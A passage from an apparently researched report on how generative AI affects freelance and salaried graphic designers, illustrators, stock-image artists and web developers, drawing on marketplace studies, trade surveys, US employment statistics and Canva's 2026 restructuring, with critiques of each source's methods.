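Other clients make a first version themselves. A graphic designer said that many now send her an AI-generated idea as the brief, and she has to redo it. A web developer said that clients often build 60 to 70% of a software project with AI, get stuck, and then need a fairly senior developer to finish it. In both cases the freelancer gets less of the easy work and more of the hard work. This can suit experienced developers but leaves beginners with little to practise on.

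Hasan calls the freelancers' position an "adoption bind". Each one has a reason to use AI, because those who don't will be slower than their competitors. But once everyone is faster, clients expect to pay less, so freelancers as a group are better off only if clients order enough extra work. These freelancers described falling prices but hardly any extra demand.

Of the 16 who expected replacement, 11 thought it would mainly affect beginners, basic tasks or other fields rather than their own work. One web developer, for example, saw a very bad effect on graphic design but said that web work was still in high demand. They may be right about their own prospects, but freelancers in every group can't all be safer than the rest. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) describes a longer-term risk. Freelancers under financial pressure may rely on AI to finish jobs instead of learning the skills,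 and weaker skills then make their work worth even less.

The interviews are good evidence of how prices fall, but they don't reliably show how often this happens. Only three participants described price pressure directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices. Twenty-five of the 30 participants were students, and Hasan recruited through personal networks and Facebook groups. AI may have affected experienced designers with regular clients very differently.

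### What a fall in posts cannot show

A marketplace's records can show a drop in job listings but not what happened to the work. Suppose a marketplace lists 1,000 logo jobs in one month and 800 in the same month a year later. Some of the missing 200 clients may have generated a logo themselves, which is the task displacement that researchers are trying to measure. Others may have given the job to an employee, who could be a designer who now works faster with AI, in which case the work has moved from freelancers to payrolls, or a marketing manager, in which case no designer gets it.

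Some clients may have gone to another site or directly back to a freelancer they already knew, but Hui and colleagues can't observe work outside Upwork. They cite research from 2017 which found that few freelancers use several sites and that online and offline hiring rarely replace each other. That was well before clients could use AI instead, so the research is weak support for assuming that lost Upwork jobs are lost altogether.

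Other clients may have dropped the project because money was short. A small business in trouble may cancel a new logo long before it stops paying for data entry, and the cancelled logo would then appear as an effect of AI in a difference-in-differences estimate.

Job posts are also an imperfect measure of paid work. In Demirci and colleagues' data, as few as a quarter of posts led to a hire. If the least serious clients were the first to switch to AI, posts would have fallen more than freelancers' income did. Post counts can also understate the loss of income, because a client may still post a job but want someone to correct a generated picture instead of drawing a new one, which takes fewer hours and pays less.

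The hardest clients to count are those who never post a job. If a café opened in 2026 and made its first logo and menu with an image generator, it had no earlier job posts, so its choice doesn't cause a fall in anyone's data. To include such businesses, researchers would have to estimate how many would have hired a designer if image generators didn't exist.

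## Stock images and commissioned illustration

Stock-image sites sell finished pictures, so generated images can compete with photographs and drawings in the same search results. *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that when one large site began to accept AI images, total sales rose 82% but sales of images made without AI fell 28%. The evidence is weaker for commissioned illustration, where a client orders a picture. One Chinese study found more orders at lower average prices, while British and Japanese illustrators report losing work.

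### A stock-image site that let AI in

The 2026 figures update *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025), a study of a site with almost half a billion images and videos. Customers pay a subscription for a set number of images. Every image costs the same, and the artist gets 33% of the price, or $1 per image on a $30 plan for ten images.

In December 2022, the site announced that it would accept AI images if artists labelled them. The policy took effect six months later, but the site still banned AI in pictures of real brands, mainly because of copyright. Goldberg and Lam used the brands as their comparison group. They collected 3.3 million images under 1,841 search terms and compared 395 brand names, such as Starbucks, with ordinary terms like "tennis ball".

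| Change relative to brand terms | 2025 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
| Active artists working without AI | −22% | −29% |
| Sales of new images | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of new images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

Customers bought AI images despite the labels. Because prices were fixed, artists working without AI couldn't compete by charging less, and their income from new images probably fell about as much as their sales. The 2026 figures imply that the non-AI artists who remained each sold roughly as many new images as before (0.72/0.71), though they may already have been the stronger artists. The 29% fall in the number of non-AI artists includes any who switched entirely to AI, as well as those who left the site.

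Some artists withdrew before they faced competition from AI images. In the six months after the announcement, the number of new images made without AI fell by 14%, and the number of artists making them fell by 16%. They may have expected lower sales or objected to the policy. *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) found a similar reaction on Unsplash, another image site, which released a dataset of 25,000 images in 2020. Contributors uploaded less once their pictures became training data, two years before capable image generators reached the public.

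Buyers got more choice but not lower prices. Goldberg and Lam measured quality with software they trained on older images to predict which images would sell. By this measure, the quality of new images rose by 10% overall. It rose by 2% for images made without AI, probably because weaker artists left. But Goldberg reports that the AI images were heavily concentrated in a few kinds of picture, which may limit their value to buyers.

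The growth figures may be too high for the whole site, because the 2025 analysis gives every search term equal weight and the number of images grew proportionally more under the smaller terms. The losses may also be overstated if artists moved into brand pictures to avoid AI, which would have enlarged the comparison group. Goldberg and Lam matched the two groups differently to reduce this problem and got broadly similar results.

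### More commissions at lower average prices

In October 2022, hackers leaked NovelAI's new image generator, which drew only anime-style pictures. People in China had very little access to image generators before then, so the leak suddenly made anime pictures nearly free to produce there. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) uses 197,068 records from a large Chinese commission site to compare orders for anime characters with orders for wallpapers.

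Zhang and colleagues report that the average price fell by 64%, orders rose by 121% and revenue rose by 56%. These percentages can't all be right, because 121% more orders at 64% less each would cut revenue by 20%. The figures are consistent as changes on a logarithmic scale, where the changes in price and orders add up to the change in revenue (−0.64 + 1.21 = 0.57, close to the reported 0.56). The paper therefore probably presents logarithmic changes as percentages without converting them.

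| Outcome | Published change | Converted from logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | −64% | −47% |
| Orders | +121% | +235% |
| Revenue | +56% | +75% |

The study shows that demand for cheap pictures was large, but it doesn't give a reliable elasticity of demand. Most of the growth came from cheap orders by private customers, while the prices, number and revenue of commercial orders stayed fairly stable. If each picture had become 47% cheaper, the elasticity would be about 1.9, high enough for cheaper pictures to mean more work for artists. But the average price also falls when cheap orders make up a larger share of the total. For example, if a hypothetical site with ten commercial orders at 1,000 yuan and ten personal ones at 200 gains 40 more personal orders at 200, the average price falls by 44%, orders triple and revenue rises by 67%, although nobody pays less.

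Artists who had registered before the generator leaked won 97% of the orders afterward. Newcomers had less than five months to establish themselves before the data ended in February 2023, and established artists could use the generator too. Pay per order fell by 47% on average, so an artist's hourly earnings rose only if the time per order fell by more than that.

### Illustrators who kept drawing by hand

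*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studies the same generator's effect on Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art. The pictures are free to view, and artists earn money from subscriptions, paid requests and books. The paper compares illustrators with comic artists, who faced less competition from AI because early generators couldn't keep a character's hair and clothes the same from panel to panel. In November 2022, about 22% of new illustration posts were AI-generated, compared with 4% of comic posts.

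Established illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists. Fewer than 0.5% of these illustrators switched mainly to AI. Illustrators who joined after the launch made nearly 90% of the AI pictures. The newcomers who relied on AI each posted about 15 pictures a month, ten times as many as established illustrators. Uploads fell more among artists who drew characters from franchises that attracted many AI pictures, which suggests they were reacting to competition, not only objecting to AI in general.

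Kim and colleagues estimate that uploads fell by 14.3% among illustrators who link to sites where they sell their work. That estimate compares them with commercial comic artists, whose uploads rose by about 12% relative to those of other comic artists. The paper's coefficients imply that commercial illustrators' uploads rose by about 6% relative to those of other illustrators, so the 14.3% figure isn't good evidence that professionals withdrew more than amateurs.

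Upload counts also don't measure income. An artist with plenty of paid commissions may post fewer free pictures, so the Pixiv results could be compatible with the growth in orders on the Chinese site. However, illustrations on Pixiv received fewer bookmarks after the launch, and artists there need viewers' attention to find paying customers.

### What illustrators report

In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed its 12,500 members and other authors about AI. It received 787 responses, according to The Bookseller. The downthetubes article *Society of Authors survey reveals a third of translators* reports that 26% of the illustrators who responded had lost work to generative AI and 37% said their work had lost value because of it. Only some of the 787 respondents were illustrators. If 100 of them were, the 26% figure would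 have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

Two years later, five British creators' groups, including the Society of Authors and the Association of Illustrators, published a joint report on AI. It said a third of illustrators had lost commissions, according to MLex's *Generative AI leading to new kind of industrial collapse*. The share may have risen from about a quarter, or the figures may differ because different people answered the two surveys.

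In both 2025 and 2026, 58% of respondents to the Association of Photographers' member survey said they had lost commissions to AI, but the average reported loss rose from about £14,400 to £34,900, according to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work*. A few large losses can greatly raise such an average. For example, if nine photographers lost £5,000 each and one lost £304,000, the average would also be £34,900. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that the respondents' income rose by 10% over the year, so many of them may have replaced the lost commissions with other work.

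Japanese surveys give lower figures. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* reports that about 12% of creative professionals surveyed by the Freelance League of Japan said generative AI had reduced their income over the past year, and 2.7% had lost more than half of it. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* reports on a spring 2026 survey of about 300 illustrators, designers and other visual artists by the newspaper Nikkei and the Freelance Association, in which 22% had lost income, mainly because companies ordered less. Both surveys asked about lower income, a stricter test than ever having lost a commission.

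Such surveys can overstate losses because people who have suffered them have more reason to answer. The invitation to the Association of Illustrators' *AI and the Future of Illustration*, a 2026 questionnaire, mentions reduced fees and unauthorised use of artists' work, and says that decision-makers need to understand what is happening. That is a reasonable way to gather evidence for a campaign, but illustrators whose work hasn't changed may not bother to reply. About 600 of the Association of Photographers' 3,000 members answered its survey, and 58% of them reported losing work. The share among all members would be 12% if none of the others had lost work, and 92% if all of them had.

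Illustrators also have to guess why a client has stopped calling. One told Creative Boom that people used to message him regularly about album covers and beer labels, but that the past year had been "a ghost town". His former clients may have turned to AI, run short of money or found another illustrator.

The surveys can also understate losses, because they rarely reach people who have left the profession. Creative Boom also interviewed an illustrator who took a full-time design job because so little work was coming in, and another who became an art teacher. Suppose 40 out of 100 illustrators lose some work to AI, and 20 of those 40 leave the profession. A survey of the remaining 80 would show that 25% had lost work, although 40% of the original 100 had. It would also miss students who decided not to become illustrators.

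### Game illustrators in China

The best-known figure about illustrators' jobs comes from a recruiter in Hangzhou, who told the technology news site Rest of World in 2023 that illustrator jobs in China's games industry had fallen by about 70% in a year. The recruiter blamed regulation and a slowing economy as well as AI. The government had stopped licensing new games for months in 2021, and thousands of game developers had gone out of business. AI can't explain most of the year's fall if Zhang and colleagues are right that image generators hardly affected China before October 2022. But *Number of game illustrator jobs in China is down 70%*, an article on the trade site Game World Observer, presented the fall as a result of AI.

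The illustrators' accounts are better evidence of what AI did. Amber Yu, a freelancer, used to earn 3,000 to 7,000 yuan ($430 to $1,000) for a promotional poster. From February 2023, game companies generated the posters themselves with AI and offered Yu a tenth of the old rate to fix details such as lighting and misshapen bodies. At a studio in Chongqing, five of the 15 character illustrators lost their jobs that year, and a colleague thought AI was partly the cause. The head of another studio, in Chengdu, said AI could polish pictures but couldn't replace any of the studio's staff, because it couldn't design for a client's specific needs.

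An artist at a large company in Guangdong said that employees used to draw one scene or character a day, but could now make 40 for their managers to choose from. The artists worked longer hours, and the company used the extra output to get more options, so it didn't lead to more finished games or more jobs. The headline of *开发者对AI提效的反思* (2026), from the Chinese games outlet 游戏研究社, quotes a developer who had never seen a game fail because its art took too long. If art isn't what holds games back, making it faster won't lead to many more games, and studios are more likely to spend less on illustrators.

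Later figures cover much broader groups. Global Neighbours reports that demand for visual designers in all industries on the recruitment site Zhaopin was 21% lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and describes falling company revenue and the weak economy as the main pressures. 钛媒体's *全球30%游戏从业者过去一年被裁，35%的公司已经因为AI“不想招人了”* reports that a 2026 survey of game workers worldwide found that 30% had lost their jobs in the past year and that AI had made 35% of companies less keen to hire. The article concludes that AI's first effect doesn't seem to be directly replacing people. Neither source shows how many Chinese game illustrators have found other work since 2023.

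### When a picture is good enough

Illustration may be more exposed to AI than other design work because the brief is short and the client can judge the result at a glance, as with a simple logo. Clients can therefore choose among many generated pictures without paying anyone to check them, whereas a web application needs testing.

A client may also choose AI while preferring the illustrator's work, if the price difference is large enough. Suppose a café owner values an illustrator's menu drawing at $300 and a generated one at $220. The illustrator charges $200 and the generated picture costs $1. The owner gains $100 by hiring the illustrator ($300 − $200) but $219 by using AI ($220 − $1), so they choose AI. To win the job, the illustrator would have to charge less than $81. That limit falls by a dollar for every dollar the generated picture gains in value to the owner, even if the illustrator's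 work is as good as before.

In a story retold by MIT Media Lab, a company ordered 65 sketches from a Chinese illustrator at 120 yuan ($17.70) each. The company liked the first draft and paid for it at once, but a few days later it replaced the illustrator with an AI tool that cost two cents an image. The full order would have cost about $1,150 from the illustrator and $1.30 from the tool. The illustrator thought the AI pictures were "pretty good".

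The argument is weaker when a client needs many matching pictures, as the difference between comics and illustrations on Pixiv shows. But this need protects artists less than it did in 2023, because current models can draw the same character in a new pose. Buyers also can't tell by looking at a picture whether it infringes someone's copyright. Goldberg and Lam think this helps explain why buyers still pay a stock site for images, including AI ones, when they could generate their own.

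### Who still pays for human-made art

The same calculation favours the illustrator when the client cares who made the picture. If a publisher values a well-known artist's cover at $5,000 and a generated one at $1,000, it gains $3,000 by paying the artist $2,000 and only $999 by paying $1 for the generated cover. Some of the extra value may come from the artist's name, and some from not putting off customers who dislike AI.

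Some illustrators seem to benefit. aicentral's *The Market for Imperfection*, which draws on interviews with agents and artists, reports that some of them thrived in 2025, helped by demand for visibly handmade work. One illustrator said in Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration* that business had never been busier. But a reputation doesn't guarantee work. Sasha Lsrblst, an illustrator for 16 years whose clients have included Adobe and Universal, was thinking of giving up. At six conferences in a year, the illustrator Kyle Webster found that most of the freelancers without an agent were struggling too. Agents choose whom they represent, so their clients' success doesn't show that an agent would have helped the others.

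Video game players have complained about the use of AI, but complaints don't always stop people from buying. In 2023, after players objected to an AI-made poster for the mobile game *Alchemy Stars*, its developer promised not to use AI artwork. One player told Rest of World that saying something was made by AI would make it feel cheap. Three years later, the developer of *Arc Raiders* described the backlash against AI in games as "sensational", according to Bloomberg's *AI Mistakes Are Infuriating Gamers as Developers Seek Savings* (2026). The game was caught up in the backlash but was still a surprise hit.

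The stock-image results suggest that many business customers don't mind AI either, since they bought labelled AI images at the same price as other images. They wanted a usable picture rather than a particular artist's work, so the result doesn't rule out a premium for named illustrators. But that premium would have to be large to make up for lost commissions. If four-fifths of commissions went to AI and fees for the rest rose by half, illustrators as a group would still earn 70% less.

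## Designers on company payrolls

US employers had 197,830 graphic designers on their payrolls in May 2025, 7.7% fewer than a year earlier, according to Adobe's *The Economic State of Creative Professions* (2026), a compilation of official statistics. The number of web and digital interface designers rose slightly. The survey behind these figures leaves out the self-employed, so illustrators' lost commissions hardly affect the count, which falls only when employers dismiss designers or leave vacancies unfilled.

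| | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic designers employed | 214,260 | 197,830 | −7.7% |
| Graphic designers' median pay | about $61,300 | $62,960 | +2.7% |
| Interface designers employed | 111,400 | 113,330 | +1.7% |
| Interface designers' median pay | $98,090 | $104,000 | +6.0% |

The 2024 figures for interface designers come from *Web and Digital Interface Designers*, a page on a salary website that republishes government data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 211,890 graphic designers in May 2022, around the time the first capable image generators appeared. The number of graphic designers rose by about 1% over the next two years and fell sharply in the third.

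### When the fall happened

The survey is poorly suited to showing when such a fall happened. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers every May and November, and each May estimate combines the latest round with the previous five. The 2025 estimate therefore shares four rounds with the 2024 estimate and replaces the other two, November 2021 and May 2022, with November 2024 and May 2025. If all rounds counted equally, the two new rounds would make up a third of the estimate, so they would need to contain about 23% fewer graphic designers than the two they replaced (3 × 7.7%) to lower the total by 7.7%. That drop would have built up over about three years, rather than the one year between the estimates.

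In the actual calculation, the bureau also scales the answers to recent total employment, so the estimate quickly reflects job losses across a whole industry. If firms replace some of their designers with other workers but keep the same number of staff, the change can take three years to appear in full.

Large employers add to the problem. According to an archived page of *Frequently Asked Questions* about the survey, the bureau includes nearly all of the largest workplaces, but only once every three years. If a retailer's head office reported 300 graphic designers in May 2022 and 200 in May 2025, all three years of cuts would enter the estimate at once, in 2025. The same page warns that pooling survey rounds makes the data less useful for comparisons over time. *OEWS Wages*, from California's Employment Development Department, also cautions that three years of data are less likely to capture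 year-to-year changes.

The fall probably isn't due to chance in which employers were sampled, though. The 2022 estimate had a relative standard error of 0.8%, a measure of how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. If the 2024 and 2025 estimates are equally precise, the margin of error on the change between them is about 4,600 designers, far less than the recorded fall of 16,430. Changes in job titles are a more plausible source of error. A company that renames its graphic designer a "digital designer" may move that job into another category even though the work is the same.

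Comparing May 2022 with May 2025 avoids some of these problems, because the two estimates share no rounds, and shows a fall of 6.6%. The number of employed graphic designers has therefore probably fallen, but the decline may have been gradual, and the survey doesn't identify its cause. In May 2019, printing employed 19,910 graphic designers, more than any other industry except specialised design services (27,720) and advertising and public relations (21,650), according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. When a printing company closes because its customers have moved online, its designers lose their jobs whether or not anyone uses an image generator.

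### Pay after inflation

After inflation, graphic designers' median pay was 1.2% lower in 2025 than in 2015. In 2025 dollars, it rose 3% from about $63,700 in 2015 to $65,600 in 2019, then fell 4% to $62,960 in 2025. Adobe dates the start of the decline to after 2020. Prices were rising quickly in 2021 and early 2022, before image generators were widely available, so AI can't have started the decline, though it may have made it harder for designers' pay to recover.

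The 17.8% rise for interface designers is probably too high. The government had no separate category for them in 2015, so Adobe used web developers' pay that year as the starting point. Official statistics now separate the two groups, and web developers earn less, with a median of $92,650. Their pay has risen only about 5% after inflation from the same starting point. If the old category covered roughly the same jobs as today's two combined, the comparable gain is between 5% and 18%. Even a 5% gain is better than graphic designers' 1.2% loss.

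### Job losses across the creative industries

Politano (2026) reports in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* that American creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Media employment had previously fallen this hard for this long only around the recessions of 2001 and 2008, but this time there was no general recession.

Most of these losses were outside graphic design. Film and sound recording accounted for nearly half, and written publishing for more than 70,000. Broadcasting, streaming, graphic design and the remaining sectors together lost a few tens of thousands. Politano identifies graphic design as one of the sectors where the downturn is unusual, because its employment had been steady in earlier years, while newspapers and magazines have been cutting jobs for decades.

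Politano names several other causes, including mergers in Hollywood, production moving abroad and audiences leaving traditional media for social media creators. None of them applies very directly to a company that designs logos, so AI is a more plausible cause there than in film. But Politano counts jobs by industry, so the total for graphic design firms includes their accountants and sales staff and omits designers who work in other industries, such as banking.

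Politano's main evidence for an effect of AI is that every part of the digital arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment is growing. This works like an informal difference-in-differences comparison, with concert halls and theatres as the unaffected group. They are a poor comparison because the pandemic had closed them and they were still recovering during part of the period. The move to social media also hurts magazines and television much more than it hurts concerts. Politano acknowledges that the size of AI's effect is extremely hard to prove, partly because media companies, wanting to avoid a public backlash and protect their copyrights, keep quiet about using AI.

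### Separating California's causes

Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026) tries to separate the causes for California, where creative industries lost about 114,000 jobs between late 2022 and 2025, falling from 848,000 to 734,000. It uses a method called shift-share analysis, which divides a change in employment into three parts:

- The national part is the change that would have happened if the industry in California had grown at the same rate as total American employment.
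- The industry part is the extra change that would have happened if it had instead grown at the same rate as that industry nationwide.
- The regional part is whatever remains.

In an invented example, California has 1,000 jobs in design firms. Total American employment grows by 3%, while employment in design firms falls by 5% nationwide and by 12% in California.

| Part | Calculation | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
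| National | 1,000 × 3% | +30 |
| Industry | 1,000 × (−5% − 3%) | −80 |
| Regional | 1,000 × (−12% − (−5%)) | −70 |
| Total | 1,000 × −12% | −120 |

Otis College attributes about half of California's real loss to trends in the industries and the other half, 57,000 jobs, to conditions in the state. California has high housing and business costs and a large share of the film industry, which cut production after years of overspending on streaming. In advertising, which is more relevant to graphic designers, clients moved their money from television and print to shorter, cheaper digital formats, and large agencies merged.

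The report concludes that AI isn't responsible for the losses, but the shift-share analysis can't establish that, because it has no separate part for AI. If AI reduced the number of designers across the country, the loss would appear in the industry part, and some of that loss would appear in the regional part if Californian firms adopted AI sooner than others.

Otis College therefore adds two tests based on AI exposure scores. The Californian industries that did worst compared with their counterparts elsewhere weren't the most exposed, which is reasonable evidence that AI didn't cause the regional part. Employment in the most exposed quarter of California's creative occupations also grew faster than employment statewide. That group includes software developers, writers and artists, so growth in one occupation could easily conceal a decline in another. Actors and dancers, whose exposure is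 low, lost jobs during a slump in filming, which made the exposed occupations look better.

### A comparison of exposed and less exposed artists

For a more formal test, Makridis (2025), in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, compared artistic occupations with different exposure scores from 2017 to 2024. The scores come from Eloundou and colleagues' index of exposure to language models. Makridis used an event study, a form of difference-in-differences that produces a separate estimate for each year. In its simplest form, the equation is:

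y(o, t) = a(o) + c(t) + β(t) × x(o)

y is an outcome for occupation o in year t, such as the logarithm of average earnings. a(o) allows for permanent differences between occupations, c(t) covers whatever affects all artists in a given year, and x(o) is the exposure score. β(t) measures how much better or worse the more exposed occupations did relative to the less exposed ones in year t, compared with a base year. For example, composers score about 0.70 and dancers about 0.04, so if β were −0.10 in 2023, composers' earnings would have fallen by about 6% relative to dancers' since the base year. If the parallel-trends assumption holds, the estimates for the years before ChatGPT should be close to zero.

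Makridis found little sign of lower earnings, with estimates near zero and sometimes slightly positive. Employment grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations in 2023 in some but not all versions of the analysis. The uncertainty was considerable, and in *Post-ChatGPT*, an interview from the W. P. Carey School of Business, Makridis stresses that the data cover only the early days of generative AI.

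In a Census Bureau household survey that includes freelancers, the clearest change was that artists in exposed occupations worked longer hours from 2022 onward. Their earnings rose modestly in 2023, but part of that gain had faded by 2024. Annual earnings can hold steady while hourly pay falls. If hours rose by 5% and earnings by 2%, for example, hourly pay would fall by about 3%. Data on working artists also leave out anyone who has given up and taken another job.

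This method could detect an effect of image generators only if the occupations they harm also had higher language-model scores than the rest. The scores that Makridis lists in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing* give reason to doubt this. Art directors and disc jockeys both score about 0.50, although only art directors work mainly with pictures.

Suppose image generators cut the earnings of animators and illustrators by 10% but don't affect disc jockeys or choreographers. Animators (0.54) and disc jockeys (0.50) have high scores, while illustrators (0.28, a score invented for this example) and choreographers (0.28) have low ones. Average earnings fall by 5% in both groups, so comparing them shows no effect of AI, even though two of the four occupations lost 10%.

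Another weakness of Makridis's employer data is that they come from the same pooled survey that makes the fall in graphic designers hard to date. The November 2022 round covered a pay period before ChatGPT's release at the end of that month. Only one of the six rounds in the May 2023 estimate therefore came after the release, and three of the six in the May 2024 estimate did. A sudden change in how many artists firms employ would look small and gradual in these data.

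Makridis's results are consistent with the fall in the number of graphic designers, since that number was still slightly higher in May 2024 than in May 2022. The study is only indirect evidence about graphic designers. In the Gallup article, Makridis mentions design as another field that may learn from artists' experience. Still, the findings make a general collapse in artists' earnings before 2025 unlikely.

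### What job advertisements show

Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work* (2026) reports that American job postings for creative professionals rose by 8%, from about 10,500 in September 2025 to 11,300 in April 2026. Adobe concludes that AI is redistributing creative work rather than replacing creative workers. Adobe sells design software and AI image tools, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

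The 8% rise is weak evidence because Adobe changed its data source between the two dates. The September postings came from the job site Indeed and two portfolio sites for designers, Behance and Dribbble. After Indeed changed its policy, Adobe got the April postings from Revelio Labs, a company that collects employment data. The number of creative postings can easily differ by more than 8% between two sources, because they collect and label postings differently. Seasonal hiring could also account for some of the change between September and April.

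Companies asked for AI skills in 15% of postings, up from 10%. If the figures are accurate, postings with AI skills rose from about 1,050 to 1,700, while those without them rose by only about 150, or less than 2%. About four-fifths of the growth was therefore in postings with AI skills. Medium-sized and large companies asked for them in 18% of their postings and small ones in 8%. Larger companies' share of all postings rose from 64% to 69%, but that shift accounts for only about half a percentage point of the rise from 10% to 15%.

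In Adobe's interviews, several designers said they were making fewer social media posts because clients now generated their own, while demand for major advertisements held steady. Some companies allow AI for mockups but ban it from finished advertisements. These companies still need a designer for the final version, though perhaps for fewer hours.

### Junior designers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a relative fall in employment among young workers across AI-exposed occupations, but not among experienced ones. Most evidence of such a pattern among designers is indirect.

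The pay figures suggest that the losses didn't fall only on juniors and leave everyone else unaffected. When employers cut junior posts, low salaries disappear from the survey, and the median rises even if nobody gets a raise. If all 16,430 of the lost graphic design jobs had been in the lower-paid half, the new median would have been the salary previously at about the 54th percentile, which on the 2022 pay scale was 4% or 5% above the old median. The median rose by only 2.7%, about the same as inflation, so either employers also cut better-paid designers, or pay for those who kept their jobs rose more slowly than prices. This test is imprecise too, because the survey pools three years of answers.

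Interviews give some idea of how junior posts can disappear. Otis College spoke to more than 20 people in visual effects, animation, video editing and software, and none said that AI had replaced an entire role. But one video editor was told that there was no longer a budget for an assistant editor and that some great tools were available instead. The company could manage without an assistant if the tools saved the editor enough time, even if they couldn't do everything an assistant does.

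Assistant editors also learn by working beside experienced ones, so a company that cuts assistant jobs to save on salaries may later have nobody to promote. Otis College says such cuts aren't yet happening on a large scale, though several people it interviewed were worried about them. Graphic designers weren't among the groups it chose to interview.

The same interviews suggest one reason job losses could lag behind the technology. Another video editor kept quiet about using AI for fear of seeming expendable. A manager who doesn't know that a task now takes an hour instead of a day has no reason to cut a job.

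Competition for junior jobs can increase even if the number of jobs doesn't fall. Adobe estimates that about 12 million American adults are training to move into creative work, three times the number of current creative professionals and students of creative subjects combined. More than nine in ten would be changing careers, and 77% consider AI very important to their plans. Adobe extrapolated the estimate from an online survey, and many of these people may never apply for a job. But if only 1% of them looked for work as graphic designers, that would be 120,000 applicants for an occupation with fewer than 200,000 salaried jobs.

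### Canva's restructuring

On 4 November 2026, the Australian company Canva, whose software lets people without design training make posters and presentations, announced changes affecting 1,271 employees, or 22% of its staff. Some will lose their jobs, some will change roles and some will have to move (Stan, *‘The hardest moment in our thirteen-year history’*, 2026). Canva didn't disclose how many belong to each group, and it wouldn't confirm the number of job losses when Information Age asked (*Canva cuts jobs in major restructure affecting 1,200 staff*, 2026). The 22% is therefore an upper limit on the share of staff who will lose their jobs.

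Canva's chief executive, Melanie Perkins, wrote in a note to employees that growth had slowed for the first time in a decade. In August, the company had cut its forecast for 2026 revenue growth from 30% to 20%. It is now merging three departments, removing layers of management, combining narrow specialist roles into broader ones and making Sydney the base for more of its teams. Perkins wrote that "new technology" was changing what people create and what they expect from software, but she didn't refer directly to generative AI.

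Creative Bloq's *Canva's mass layoffs are a warning sign for creative tech* blames AI anyway, arguing that the companies that spread AI image tools are now suffering from them. This is plausible, since someone who can get a birthday invitation from a chatbot may not pay for Canva. In that case, AI reduces demand for Canva's product, and employees can lose their jobs even if AI can't do any of their work.

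AI could also have contributed in other ways. Canva may need fewer designers and programmers because AI makes them faster, which would be the kind of task displacement that threatens designers elsewhere. Or the company may be moving money and staff to new products. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported that the restructuring would prepare Canva to build products related to AI, according to Xinhua's *Australian design company Canva restructure to impact 22 pct of workforce* (2026). Capital Brief's *‘This is a new bar’* reports that before the cuts, co-founder Cliff Obrecht pointed staff to the AI company Anthropic's rapid releases and warned that Canva had to work as fast to compete, in a message he later deleted. The message shows that AI companies were putting pressure on Canva, but not that AI was doing its employees' jobs.

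There are also ordinary explanations. A company that hired for 30% growth and gets 20% may have too many employees. Perkins also wrote that having staff in 37 countries had made it harder to bring the right people together, which could be a reason to relocate jobs with or without AI.

Better evidence would be a list of the jobs Canva cuts and a record of what happens to the work afterward. If Canva dismissed half the designers in a team, the rest used AI to produce as much as before, and the company didn't refill the posts when growth recovered, AI displacement would be the most likely explanation. If it cut designers, accountants and managers in equal proportion, slow growth would explain more of the cuts. Canva's earlier dismissal of most of its technical writers, in 2025, is easier to link to AI, because they mainly produce explanatory text, which language models write well. But the company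 may also have decided that it needed fewer manuals.

A single company's layoffs are also weak evidence about the whole occupation. If all 1,271 affected employees were designers in the United States and all of them lost their jobs, the number of graphic and interface designers on American payrolls would fall by 0.4%. The official count of graphic designers fell by almost 13 times as many jobs between May 2024 and May 2025. Employers can cause much of such a fall without announcing anything, by not replacing designers who leave.

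## Web and software developers in payroll and job-posting data

Few datasets count front-end developers separately, so most of the evidence on AI and their jobs is about software developers in general. This evidence is more direct than the evidence on designers, especially for juniors, because economists have tracked young developers' employment in payroll records. US employment in coding jobs has kept growing since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but much more slowly than before, and employment of the youngest developers has fallen. Economists disagree about how much of either change is due to AI.

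### Front-end postings and web-developer counts

The most specific figures on front-end work come from TalentNeuron, a company that analyses job advertisements worldwide. Between January 2024 and January 2025, postings for front-end developers fell by 25%, while those for full-stack developers, who build both the front end and the back end, rose by 9%, according to LeadDev's *Does AI spell the death of front-end engineering?* (2025). Some employers probably advertised for one person to do both kinds of work. But the rise in full-stack postings could have fully offset the fall in front-end ones only if there were about 2.8 times as many full-stack postings to begin with (25/9), and LeadDev does not give the number of postings of either kind.

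Front-end postings stalled in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and hadn't returned to their peak by August 2025. ChatGPT therefore can't have started the slump, though AI tools may have prolonged it. Sarah Doughty, a recruitment adviser, told LeadDev there were fewer front-end roles than ten years earlier and companies preferred full-stack developers for their flexibility. She hadn't yet seen AI affect how her clients hired front-end developers.

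Lars Faye, who co-founded a web development agency, told the same outlet that no developer he knew had lost work because a client used AI. But he had put off hiring an intern, a kind of decision that barely shows up in employment data. He did so partly because his budget was limited and partly because AI coding tools had made the agency more productive.

Newer figures cover web development as a whole. On Upwork, web development job posts fell by a larger percentage than those in any other category between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Official counts don't show a clear trend for web developers because the older counts combined them with interface designers, who may account for most of the combined group's 28.3% growth between 2019 and 2024.

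### Slower growth in coding jobs

In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Federal Reserve Board economists Leland Crane and Paul Soto used a monthly government survey of households to count people in occupations where programming is an important skill. These "coders" made up about 3.7% of American workers in 2022, or 5.8 million people. They include programmers, software developers, database administrators and a survey category that combines computer scientists with web developers.

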